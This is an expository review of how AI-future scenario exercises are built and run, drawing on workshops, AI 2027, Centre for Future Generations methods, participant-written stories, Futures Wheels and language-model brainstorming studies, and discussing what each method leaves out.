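# Scenario exercises about the future of AI: how they work and how participants reason in them

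## What a scenario exercise is and what it asks people to judge

A scenario describes one possible future and how it comes about. It is meant to help people think and is not necessarily a prediction. In a scenario exercise, people build, read, see or act out a scenario in a structured session and give judgements about it. The method is about seventy years old, and military planners, oil companies and climate scientists used it long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). It appeals to people who have to plan for AI because they disagree about how fast the technology will advance and must make many of their decisions before they agree.

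Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes one such session, which the organisation held with the Windfall Trust in Washington, D.C., on 29 and 30 July 2026. About a third of the 46 participants came from industry, including the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Most of the others came from trade unions and civil society groups, and a few from development institutions.

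All participants worked with the same two descriptions of 2030. In "Slow", AI improves at a decelerating pace and stays mostly in knowledge work; people lose hours and steady contracts, but unemployment never rises enough to alarm a government. In "Fast", AI and robotics advance more quickly than today, and jobs vanish faster than new ones appear. The organisers set the task in an announcement before the event, Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*. Participants were to imagine living in each future, then work back to what institutions should start doing in 2026 under either one. Small groups amended and added to a starter list of draft recommendations and voted for the proposals they found most promising. The organisers wrote up the results without attributing any view to a named person. Participants completed the exercise even though they disagreed about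 how likely each future was.

### The stages of an exercise

Exercises differ in length and subject but share six stages. Somebody builds the scenario and somebody presents it. The participants imagine it, judge it and respond to it, and somebody keeps a record.

The organisers in Washington built the scenarios beforehand, drawing partly on an OECD report that modelled several paths for AI capability up to 2030. Participants can also help build the scenarios. In *Futures empathy for foresight research and practice*, Lambert, Selin and Chermack describe two-day workshops at four companies in 2019, with about 80 executives and employees in all. The participants chose the forces they considered most powerful and most uncertain and combined them in a grid (the two-axis method). Researchers wrote scenarios from the grid, asked the participants whether these were plausible, relevant and challenging,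 and revised them based on the answers.

The presenter then gives people a prompt, which may be a text, an image, an object or a simulation. Next, people imagine the future, which is the least visible stage because it happens in their heads. An organiser can simply leave time for reading and talk, but Lambert and colleagues structured this stage more deliberately. After participants had tested their companies' plans against the written scenarios, the facilitators asked them to set those scenarios aside, close their eyes and picture the world as if they had travelled to 2060. Participants described that world's technology and politics and explained how their company had come to flourish in it. Then they tested their plans against the original scenarios again. Lambert and colleagues justify such techniques by arguing that people who judge the future rely on whatever they can most easily recall,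 which comes only from the past.

It is easier to keep judging a scenario separate from responding to it if the organiser puts the two tasks in order. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise that the International Monetary Fund held in December 2025. Both of its scenarios assumed rapid progress in AI capabilities over five years, but they differed in how quickly the economy adopted the technology. The exercise dealt with the economic effects under existing policies separately from the policies that governments might change. If the scenarios had already included a good policy response, participants could not have seen what would happen without one. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, also leaves any UK government intervention out of its five scenarios,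 so that officials can test their own proposals against them.

The only record of a session is what somebody wrote down. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe their own AI workshop, where groups of four or five read a scenario and discussed it for about an hour while a moderator noted the main points. Each session ended with a short debrief. Notes like these record the conclusions and some of the argument. A vote count like the one in Washington shows only that a proposal was popular, and a supporter of wider unemployment insurance may have had either future in mind, or neither.

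### Four questions that people confuse

Participants consider whether they can picture the future described, whether it could happen, how probable it is, and what to do about it. Organisers do not always separate these four questions.

To picture a future, people need details, such as what a working day looks like and who has lost what. They judge whether it is plausible by explaining how it could happen, through a chain of events in which each step makes sense given the one before. To judge how probable it is, they need to give a number or at least a ranking. How they choose to respond depends on what they value as well as what they expect.

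The futures cone, a diagram from futures studies, covers part of this by sorting futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable. In *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today’s Policy Discussions*, Lee (2025) describes using it with students and faculty at Georgetown University, who had to envision AI futures of all four kinds. The cone does not cover picturing, because it sorts the futures themselves and not what happens in the mind of the person considering them.

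Yet a future can be easy to picture and still contradict itself. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents software that generates scenarios, and one of its examples comes from the oil market. A cartel of producers imposes an embargo and later splits. Neither event is odd, and anyone can picture the embargo still in force after the split. But an embargo needs producers who act together, so that ending contradicts the split. Checking each event on its own would miss the contradiction.

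Plausible futures can also be incompatible with one another. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes a workshop at Unum Limited, a British provider of employee insurance. Groups received cards with opposed statements, for example that AI creates high-skilled jobs and that AI displaces workers on a large scale, and had to map events that could plausibly lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. A group may well find a sensible path to either outcome, but to the extent that the two are incompatible, they cannot both be more likely than not.

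People can also sometimes choose a response without judging how likely each future is. In Washington they could vote without settling this because the organisers had asked for actions worth taking in both futures. Likelihood mattered where the right action depended on the future. Participants in the discussions of global impacts tended to think training was most relevant in "Slow", and leaned towards public investment and social protection in "Fast", so a government with one budget for both has to consider which future is more likely.

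Some exercises ask each question in a separate activity. In the two-day workshop on the semiconductor industry in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), participants place risks on a grid of likelihood against severity. Later they vote for the scenarios they find most relevant and desirable, and finally they list measures to bring about the ideal future. If an organiser asked only which scenario people "favoured", the answers wouldn't show whether people thought it likely or desirable.

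### Why a scenario is not a forecast

A probability forecast attaches a number to an outcome that people can later check, such as "Unemployment in the United States will pass 10 percent in 2030." The "Fast" future is not a single outcome of this kind, because it combines claims about AI capability, robotics, jobs and wealth, and some of these may come true without the others. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) distinguishes prediction, which is meant to find one likely outcome, from foresight, which is meant to consider a range of outcomes and which of them people would want.

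Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Scenario Culture* why it is hard to assign meaningful probabilities to scenarios. If an energy scenario gives the price of electricity as a path over time, the real price will almost certainly not follow that path exactly, so the scenario's probability, taken literally, is close to zero, as is that of every rival scenario. Bands such as "high", "medium" and "low" help, but modellers must then decide what price counts as high. A set of scenarios may also not cover every possibility, in which case a forecaster has to reserve some probability for "something else". Users can sometimes change a scenario's probability too, for example when a government reads about mass unemployment and acts on it.

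The British government scenarios raise several of these difficulties. The Government Office for Science describes its five scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and expects the real future to combine elements of all of them. Dividing 100 percent probability among them therefore makes little sense. The office also treats their likelihood as outside the scope of its work.

The Oxford school of scenario planning, based at the university's Saïd Business School, turns this into the principle that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Ramirez and colleagues argue that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. The school also argues that managers already have a "ghost scenario", the often unspoken picture of the future on which their current strategy rests. Managers asked for the most probable future will very likely describe the ghost scenario, while asking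 them what else could happen gives them permission to contradict it. At Unum, the ghost scenario was largely an extension of present trends, with moderate disruption from AI. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners listed 15 such assumptions about the future, and one of the resulting scenarios explored how measures against climate change might fail. Until then, the team had seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. Teachers of the method wrote up both cases with a manager from each company, so the cases are more useful as illustrations of the idea than as evidence that it works.

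Leaving out probabilities has a drawback. Gary Dolphin of National Grid, which runs much of Britain's energy network, said in 2014 that the company applied no probabilities to its scenarios and liked to think each equally plausible. Wheatcroft and colleagues reply that this wording encourages people to treat all the scenarios as equally likely. They add that a planner who drops a scenario for being too unlikely has already judged its likelihood without saying so. The objection is a good one because the Oxford rule helps people imagine freely while they build scenarios, but gives a finance ministry no basis for deciding how much to spend on each, so officials will guess privately. Wheatcroft and colleagues mention a workable compromise, which is to analyse every scenario separately and discuss relative likelihood afterwards.

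### From nuclear war to AI

The method grew out of American military planning in the 1950s. Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He wrote out how a nuclear war might begin and proceed. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causal processes and decision points. The decision points make a scenario useful to a planner because they mark where someone could act differently. RAND also built games around scenarios. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite a 1973 report by RAND's Peter deLeon on games in which a manager gave two opposing teams one situation after another.

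Pierre Wack, of the oil company Shell, became the best-known of the people who brought the method into business. By 1972 Shell's planners had a family of scenarios, from one in which producing countries restricted the supply of oil to one in which no crisis came and growth continued. When the embargo came in 1973, the company's leaders had already worked through the consequences of an oil shortage, though the planners had not forecast its cause. As Abdelwahed and colleagues note, the scenarios dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply and did not centre on a war, and the set also included the future without a crisis.

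Climate scientists took up scenarios in the following decades, and in the 2020s the method spread to AI. The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts, and replaced it in June 2026 because the technology had changed so much. RAND returned to the format with tabletop exercises, guided games in which players respond to unfolding events. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 of these exercises, each about two hours long, held between April 2025 and May 2026. AI scenario writers also read one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, consulted existing scenarios such as AI 2027 while drafting its own, and met regularly with other researchers in an informal AI Scenarios Network. Agreement between two sets of AI scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the writers had worked alone.

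### Who writes the scenarios in computing research

In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) examined how often computer scientists use scenarios and with whom. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that use scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Of the 555 records they found, 59 qualified. There were an average of two papers a year until 2020, compared with 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI is the main subject of 21 papers (36 percent), all but one from 2022 or later.

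The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what the people affected by a technology need and value. Twelve papers aimed to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures, ten to provoke ethical reflection, ten to anticipate threats, and five to explore how people see a new technology before its launch. None of the five aims was to estimate how probable a future is.

Barnett and colleagues also recorded who wrote the scenarios and how much say the participants had. They define an expert as someone with a professional background in the technology or field in question.

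| Part played by participants | Written by experts | By experts and non-experts | By non-experts | By language models | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None outside the research team | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Consulted: they rate or comment | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Included: they can alter what researchers propose | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Collaborating: they help to create | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
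| Owning: they have authority over the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All papers | 29 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 59 |

Experts alone wrote the scenarios in about half of the papers. Non-experts helped write them in 28 papers and evaluated what experts had written in roughly ten more. Barnett and colleagues combine these two groups to report that non-experts played a crucial role in 64 percent of papers. That figure is accurate, but it makes the non-experts' role look a little larger than it was. The largest group in the table is the 19 papers in which experts wrote the scenarios and participants were only consulted, giving their views on a future that experts had chosen.

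The count covers only one library, and only full papers whose title or abstract contains one of a dozen search phrases. It excludes exercises by ministries, think tanks and companies. Those tend to involve mostly specialists and senior staff, as the IMF's and Fazer's did, so non-experts are probably rarer in scenario work as a whole than in these 59 papers.

The figure of two papers for language models is already out of date. Fazer and Unum both used these models to draft narratives from workshop notes. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite scenarios and evaluate them at scale. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the participants with a single AI system that plays five experts on Germany's energy transition. Each expert must state a position and give reasons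 before the panel reaches a consensus. Such a panel is cheap to convene and easy to run again, but the simulated experts are likely to share the system's blind spots, so their agreement is a weaker check than agreement between a union official and an AI developer.

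## How the scenarios are built

Scenario builders have to reduce a very large number of possible futures to a few that people can discuss in a day. For AI scenarios, they mostly use one of four methods: combining the possible outcomes of two uncertain factors, writing one detailed storyline, having participants write the stories, or starting from a single change and mapping its consequences. Each method leaves out different futures, and participants never see the ones the builder left out.

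### Crossing two uncertain factors

The two-axis method, which Lambert and colleagues used in their company workshops, starts from a decision, such as how a government should regulate AI until 2035. The axes are the two forces the group ranks highest for both importance and uncertainty. An important force whose course is nearly certain, such as population ageing, goes into every scenario as background. The group names opposite ends for each axis and writes a short story about how each of the four combinations comes about.

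The grid below is an invented example. One axis is how fast AI capabilities grow, and the other is how many organisations control the strongest systems.

| | Concentrated control | Dispersed control |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | One developer pulls years ahead, and governments come to depend on it for defence and research. | Dozens of developers in many countries own very capable systems, and no regulator can keep track of them. |
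| Slow growth | A few large companies sell similar, gradually improving products and buy up their rivals. | Cheap models of roughly equal quality spread through ordinary businesses, and competition keeps prices low. |

A group can make such a grid in a day and remember it afterwards. The corners differ clearly, so participants can check whether a plan that works in one corner also works in the opposite one. For example, a licensing scheme for AI developers looks far easier to enforce on the left of the grid than on the right.

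The weakness of the method is that two axes can represent very little. The Centre for Future Generations built its own AI scenarios from nine factors, which give a rough measure of what this grid omits. The speed axis resembles one of those factors, whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and the control axis resembles another, whether one developer leads its competitors by a year or more. The grid omits the other seven, which include whether developers know how to make very capable systems share their goals, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether the United States, the European Union and China have joined a binding safety agreement. If each of the seven has two possible outcomes, every corner of the grid contains 2⁷ = 128 different combinations, and the writer has to pick one.

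That choice can determine how participants respond. In the top left corner, a developer is a monopoly to regulate if it can control its systems and works under an international agreement, but an emergency if it lacks either. Participants who read only one version will propose measures for that version, but those measures will be recorded as responses to "fast growth, concentrated control". The label "concentrated" also covers control by a company, a government or an international consortium, which call for different policies. The grid also leaves out how quickly businesses adopt AI, the one factor that the International Monetary Fund varied between its two scenarios.

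The outcome on one axis can also affect the outcome on the other. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer with a small lead may be able to extend it quickly, so fast growth would tend to produce concentrated control. Two corners of the grid would then be much easier to explain than the other two, although the grid gives all four the same space. A group can catch this before it settles on the axes by trying to explain how each corner might come about.

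### Writing one detailed storyline

AI 2027, published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach and follows a single course of events in detail. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, four members of the forecasting nonprofit wrote the scenario's content: Daniel Kokotajlo (who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. By April 2027 in the story, an American company has built an AI that outperforms human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. Both sides use the AI to speed up their research, and the story later splits into two endings.

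According to the scenario's main page, which BMann Consulting's *Article* reproduces, the authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They weren't aiming for a particular ending. After finishing the first one, they wrote a second, more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Unlike a grid, working in this order forces writers to explain every situation by the one before it.

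AI 2027 draws on three main kinds of input: extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises, and feedback from more than 100 people. To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast something has grown and assumes that the growth will continue. AI 2027 projects, for instance, that the leading AI company's computing power will multiply by about 3.4 each year, and so by 39 over three years. Such a calculation can indicate how capable AI might be in 2027, but not how a president would react to the theft of an AI system. For decisions like that, the scenario could draw on the exercises, in which people had played governments and companies. Reviewers could point out errors in either part. The team's own pages give different counts of exercises and reviewers, and neither count shows how much any game or comment changed the text.

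The evidence also gets weaker as the story goes on. AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, the team expects major governments to consider extreme moves, and its games from that point have ended very differently. The story stays equally detailed throughout, so readers can't tell where the evidence weakens. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in an interview that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality, whereas the AI 2027 team had worked hard to be accurate. That describes the research fairly, but it fits the first half of the story much better than the second.

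Readers were also unsure what kind of claim the date in *AI 2027*'s title was. The team called the scenario their "best guess" in a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a LessWrong post also titled *AI 2027*, a reviewer who had played the game took the scenario for an attempt at a "baseline or median scenario". But according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion (the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander says they kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing the date would have been annoying.

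The most likely year for an event can differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives the intelligence explosion a 15 percent chance of happening before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 18 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, and 35 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, because the cumulative chance first passes 50 percent that year. This forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027 while believing that the explosion probably won't happen by the end of that year. A reader who mistook 2027 for the median would think the forecaster put the chance of an explosion by then at about 50 percent, when it is 35 percent.

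When a single storyline fails, it is usually because people read it as the forecast. To prevent this, AI 2027's authors wrote a second ending and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who persuaded them to change their minds on an important forecast. But a group that receives one story will still spend most of its time on that story, so an organiser who wants participants to compare futures has to supply the others.

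### From 512 combinations to about ten stories

The Centre for Future Generations also wrote its scenarios year by year, but it first used morphological analysis to choose which ones to write. This method lists the ways several factors could combine and removes the inconsistent combinations. The team started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It cut these to nine by dropping factors that work mainly through others, such as a public backlash, and factors that mostly follow from others, such as job loss. These choices are reasonable for a study of arms races and safety treaties, though a labour ministry would have wanted to keep job loss.

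The team defined each factor as a yes-or-no question. For "Powerful open-weight models", for example, the answer is yes if anyone can download at least one model whose developer used more than 10²⁷ calculations to train it. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. To reduce that number, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. Ruling out one pair removes 128 sets, a quarter of the total.

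Some of these judgements are open to question. The centre excluded an arms race between the United States and China in a world without automated AI research, because it reasoned that AI would be unlikely to become a national security priority there. Yet governments might race because they expect automation, well before anyone achieves it. Another rule says that, without a safety agreement, one developer cannot be at least a year ahead of its competitors while America's lead over China is less than a year. This is correct if the leading developer is American, but if it is Chinese, both can be true on a literal reading of the definitions, and the rule excludes that future too.

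The centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these plausible, but less relevant to policymakers than futures with misuse. Someone who reads only the finished scenarios might conclude that powerful open-weight models lead to disaster, which the centre never claimed. The centre published its filtering rules, so a careful reader can learn what was left out, but participants in an exercise rarely see such rules.

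The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten stories and drafted them. Several share the same opening years and diverge at a particular event. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. After the experts' feedback, it added a second ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without acute conflict. Two of the experts, Kokotajlo and Lifland, also wrote AI 2027, so the two projects are not independent.

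Finally, the centre added numbers to the scenarios. The computing power of the largest training run grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest group of scenarios and 3.5 in the fastest, with growth tapering off over time. Without the tapering, five years of growth would multiply the starting value by about 98 at the slower rate and about 525 at the faster one. The curves make the scenarios easier to compare, but they add no evidence for any of them, because the team chose the rates to match stories it had already written.

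This procedure covers a wider range of futures than AI 2027 but explains less. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and wrote what seemed to follow. The centre knew in advance what kind of world each story had to end in and had to find a way to get there, which is usually possible. Like the British government, the centre didn't say how likely each scenario was.

### Having participants write the stories

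Participants who receive a finished scenario can criticise it, but they start from someone else's idea of what matters. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger instead asked people to write their own scenarios about generative AI in the news. They used an online panel to recruit 52 news consumers, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers in the European Union. Before writing, everyone read a short account of what the technology could and could not do. Each participant then wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in their own society, with a setting, characters with motives, and a plot in which generative AI harmed the news environment. Participants earned £11, and the writers of the best tenth of the stories got £2 more.

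To keep out AI-written stories, the researchers blocked pasting into the text field and looked for four warning signs: a high score from an AI-text detector, less than 20 minutes of writing, less than two minutes of reading the instructions, and a style that resembled ChatGPT's. They removed 17 stories that showed at least two of these signs and 20 that were off topic, which left 119 of the original 156.

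Kieslich and colleagues sorted the harms into ten themes: media quality, politics, labour, trustworthiness, social cohesion, well-being, legal rights, education, autonomy and security. Worries about media quality, especially inaccurate and sensational reporting, appeared in nearly every story. All three groups wrote about job losses and false news. News consumers wrote more about mental health and whether they could still trust what they read, and content creators described the decline of journalism in the most detail. The few stories about hacking came mainly from developers, who also proposed technical remedies more often than the other groups.

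Kieslich and colleagues see these differences as a reason to recruit varied groups. They are probably right, but the study's design exaggerates them. In a trial run, people had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves, so in the main study the researchers told each group whom to write about. News consumers, for example, had to write about a news consumer. That almost guarantees that they will write more stories about how the news affects its audience, whatever they know or fear.

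After writing their stories, the participants considered whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would help. Between 34 and 44 percent of each group thought it would be highly effective against the harm they had described. Content creators were the most sceptical, with 29 percent expecting no effect, compared with 18 percent of developers and 15 percent of consumers. Some doubters thought readers would get used to the labels, as smokers do to warnings on cigarette packets. Others thought propagandists would not use them, a problem that is probably easier to see after inventing a propagandist for a story.

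In a second study, *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) let the writers decide whether the future was good or bad. They recruited 135 people in the United States to write stories about personal chatbots, then asked them why the effects in their stories mattered to them. They dropped 15 stories as off topic and questioned 16 people whose text a detector had flagged. Fourteen of the 16 withdrew, which suggests that the detector was mostly right, though an honest writer might also withdraw to avoid an argument. Of the remaining 106 stories, 44 percent described benefits to individuals and 38 percent described harms to individuals, with some describing both. For society as a whole, 25 percent described harms and only 5 percent described benefits.

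In these stories, individuals benefit by losing weight, learning faster and finding someone to talk to, while society loses jobs and human contact. The news study could not have shown this pattern because it asked only for harms. Kieslich and colleagues also tested whether the writers' backgrounds predicted what they wrote. The only statistically significant link was that White participants described undesirable effects more often (59 percent) than other participants did (44 percent). The researchers had not expected this, since AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour, and they warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

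Participants' stories give a researcher concrete situations and motives that a table of risks lacks, but people tend to write about what they have already heard. Kieslich and colleagues note that false news and job losses were prominent in public debate when they collected the stories about news. None of the 119 writers mentioned AI's environmental harms, though experts regularly do. The number of stories on a theme therefore reflects how readily it comes to mind under a particular set of instructions, not how likely the harm is, which nobody had asked the writers to judge.

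### Mapping consequences with a Futures Wheel

Groups use a Futures Wheel to think past the first consequence that comes to mind. The futurist Jerome Glenn devised it in the early 1970s, and it needs only paper and a pen. The group writes a change in the middle of the page, asks what would happen next, and writes the answers in a ring around the change. The group then asks the same question about each answer to get a second ring, and usually stops after a third.

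Here is part of an invented wheel. The change at its center is a free phone app that interprets speech as well as a professional interpreter does.

| First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals stop booking interpreters for routine appointments. | Fewer students train as medical interpreters. | When the app fails in a rare language, the hospital can't find a replacement. |
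| Patients who don't speak the local language see the doctor alone. | Relatives no longer sit in to interpret. | Doctors hear about problems that patients had hidden from their families. |
| The app's maker stores recordings of medical conversations. | Insurers offer to buy the recordings. | Patients keep quiet about symptoms while the app is running. |

A hospital manager could think of most of the first column alone. The third column contains a staffing problem, a benefit and a privacy problem that nobody would easily connect with a translation app. A full wheel is much larger. If every entry leads to three more, the three rounds contain 3, 9 and 27 entries, or 39 in all. Groups therefore often tire or run out of time before they finish the outer ring.

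The wheel doesn't show how large or how probable an effect is. In the example, patients tell their doctors more in one branch and less in another, and the diagram cannot show which effect is stronger. Even if each step is believable, the last may be improbable because it depends on all the steps before it. The wheel also doesn't record what might interrupt a chain, such as a law against selling medical recordings. When the exercise fails, it is typically because the group mistakes a long list of distant consequences for a list of likely ones.

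### Language models as participants and as helpers

Researchers have also tried giving the task to language models, because they don't tire in the third round. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) chose four uses of AI, from common to hypothetical: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, worked through three rounds separately. Each was given a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 percent of the third-round consequences were risks. The researchers ran the procedure 30 times for each use, separated the risks from the benefits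 and merged the duplicates. Each run produced an average of 27 to 47 distinct risks, depending on the use.

Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople also filled in wheels individually. Without AI, the experts came up with 7 to 17 distinct risks for each use and the laypeople with 14 to 20. Other experts who could ask an AI for suggestions listed more than 20. A panel of 170 specialists then rated the risks the model generated, and another 120 rated the people's risks on the same form, without knowing where they came from. They scored each risk for likelihood, severity, plausibility, novelty and usefulness to policymakers, among other things. They also judged whether it was systemic, meaning it could spread widely through markets or society.

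The panel judged 93 percent of the model's risks to be systemic. For people working without AI, the share ranged from 2 of the experts' 17 risks about griefbots to all 7 of their risks about the assisted-dying app. The model's risks scored about 2.6 to 3 out of 5 for novelty, while people's risks mostly scored below 2.3. People's risks scored higher for likelihood and severity. Different specialists rated the two sets, so small differences between the scores mean little.

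Part of the large gap in systemic risks comes from the instructions. Fröhling and colleagues had told the model to describe systemic consequences in the third round and given it a definition based on European Union guidance. The model then wrote that griefbots would overload "judiciary systems worldwide" with lawsuits, which describes an effect on society as a whole whether or not griefbots could ever cause it. In long interviews, seven senior specialists were stricter than the panel and accepted about 75 percent of the risks as systemic. One doubted that anybody could trace a collapse of social cohesion back to griefbots, and another pointed out that data breaches can happen with any AI product.

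The model's list included no environmental risks and few technical ones. A larger model does not seem to solve this. In a test, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but still almost no environmental ones. The model's risks also lacked the detail that comes from experience. The senior specialists added 19 risks, several of which start from a particular person in a particular situation. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse, and the message might never reach a school or the police. Children might grieve when a company discontinues the toy. The assisted-dying app might open a grey market in drugs. The specialists also identified electronic waste as a risk.

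A language model can also supply the initial ideas for a wheel that people then complete. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, built a system in which a language model plays people with a stake in companion chatbots, such as a parent, a pharmacist or a product manager. Each simulated person names others whom the chatbot affects, and they pass ideas through the resulting network. The system can then favour risks raised by those who connect otherwise separate groups.

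To test the system, Zhou and colleagues gave a Futures Wheel exercise to 40 people in 11 teams, mostly young chatbot users from non-Western backgrounds. Five teams first read a list of risks that AI practitioners had written in earlier workshops. The other six read an equally long list from the system. The average number of risks per team was as follows:

| Round | Teams with the practitioners' list | Teams with the system's list |
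|---|---|---|
| First | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole difference came from the second and third rounds, where people usually have the most trouble. Teams with the system's list named an average of 5.6 socioeconomic and environmental harms and 3.5 failures of the AI system itself. Teams with the practitioners' list named 2.4 such harms and no system failures. They named more risks than the other teams only in privacy and security (1.5 against 1.0).

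These results are promising, but the experiment was very small. With five teams in one group and six in the other, one or two talkative teams could account for much of the gap, and Zhou and colleagues report the averages without a significance test. They counted and classified the teams' risks but did not have anyone rate their quality, so some of the extra risks may be far-fetched. Bogucka and Quercia also worked on the study by Fröhling and colleagues, and nobody outside their group has yet repeated either experiment.

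Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of the system's own risks by matching them to 244 risks from the practitioners' workshops and evaluating the matches. A risk that no practitioner had thought of could not receive a score, so the evaluation provides little evidence of whether the system finds anything new. One of the highest novelty ratings went to the danger of relying too much on a chatbot, which researchers had already described. Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, or 44 percent, had a counterpart in the system's output. An organiser who replaced the practitioners' list with the system's would lose more than half of what the practitioners had found, so it would be safer to give teams risks from both.

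## Presenting the scenario in words, pictures and simulations

Once organisers have a scenario, they have to decide how to present it to participants. The groups in Washington worked from two descriptions, but organisers can also show people a picture, give them a mock app or put them in a room with a robot. The more detail organisers supply about the future, the less participants have to invent, and the more their answers depend on the organisers' own beliefs about it.

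### From a sentence to a staged environment

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, call for more experiments on technologies that don't exist yet. In what they call "science fiction science", researchers simulate a future technology, assign people at random to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. Random assignment sets this method apart from most scenario exercises. For example, if people assigned to a robot manager that gives reasons obey clearly more often than people assigned to one that doesn't, the reasons probably made the difference. A workshop where everyone gets the same scenario can't support that kind of conclusion.

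Rahwan and colleagues rank ways of simulating a future by realism. The first two columns below follow their scale, and the last adds what participants still have to supply.

| Presentation | Example | What participants still have to imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | A survey asks which risk of nanotechnology is most important to avoid. | Almost everything, including what the technology looks like |
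| Visual aid | The Moral Machine, a website, shows a driverless car that can't avoid a crash and asks whom it should spare. | Sound, speed and fear |
| Virtual or augmented reality | People face similar crash dilemmas in virtual reality. | Real consequences |
| Physical simulation of one situation | People take orders from a robot boss. | The society around the workplace |
| Physical simulation of a whole environment | Crews live in a purpose-built habitat as if they were on Mars. | The distance from Earth |

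Research on driverless cars has moved up this scale. Early studies used written dilemmas and found that as citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted a car that put its passengers first. The Moral Machine then collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world, and later researchers used virtual reality.

AI is easier to simulate than many other technologies because a person can secretly act as the machine, a method called the "Wizard of Oz" technique. In the robot boss experiment, the robot blinked and moved its neck automatically, but experimenters watched through cameras and controlled its decisions. Nobody can do the same for a drug that improves memory, so researchers have had to describe such drugs in words.

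The main argument for realism is that a vignette (a short written scenario, usually the same for every participant) leaves gaps. People fill these themselves, sometimes from science fiction, so two participants who read the same words may be judging different technologies. Extra context reduces this variation, but it comes from the experimenter, and Rahwan and colleagues ask when a simulation starts to create demand effects, where participants notice what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. The experimenter's views can also enter through a hidden operator, as with the robot boss. If the operator is sensible and patient, participants may be obeying a better manager than a company would actually install.

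Realism also solves only part of the validity problem. Researchers can check an ordinary experiment against the world it is supposed to describe, but the world in a science fiction experiment may never exist. Present-day participants may not react as future users would, since people often mispredict their own feelings even in situations they know well. An immersive simulation can help participants predict their reactions to the technology it depicts, but the real technology may turn out differently. About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with nanotechnology that enhanced their minds, but nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction. Society can change too. The COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, so even a flawless simulation of a care robot in 2019 would not have captured their later attitudes.

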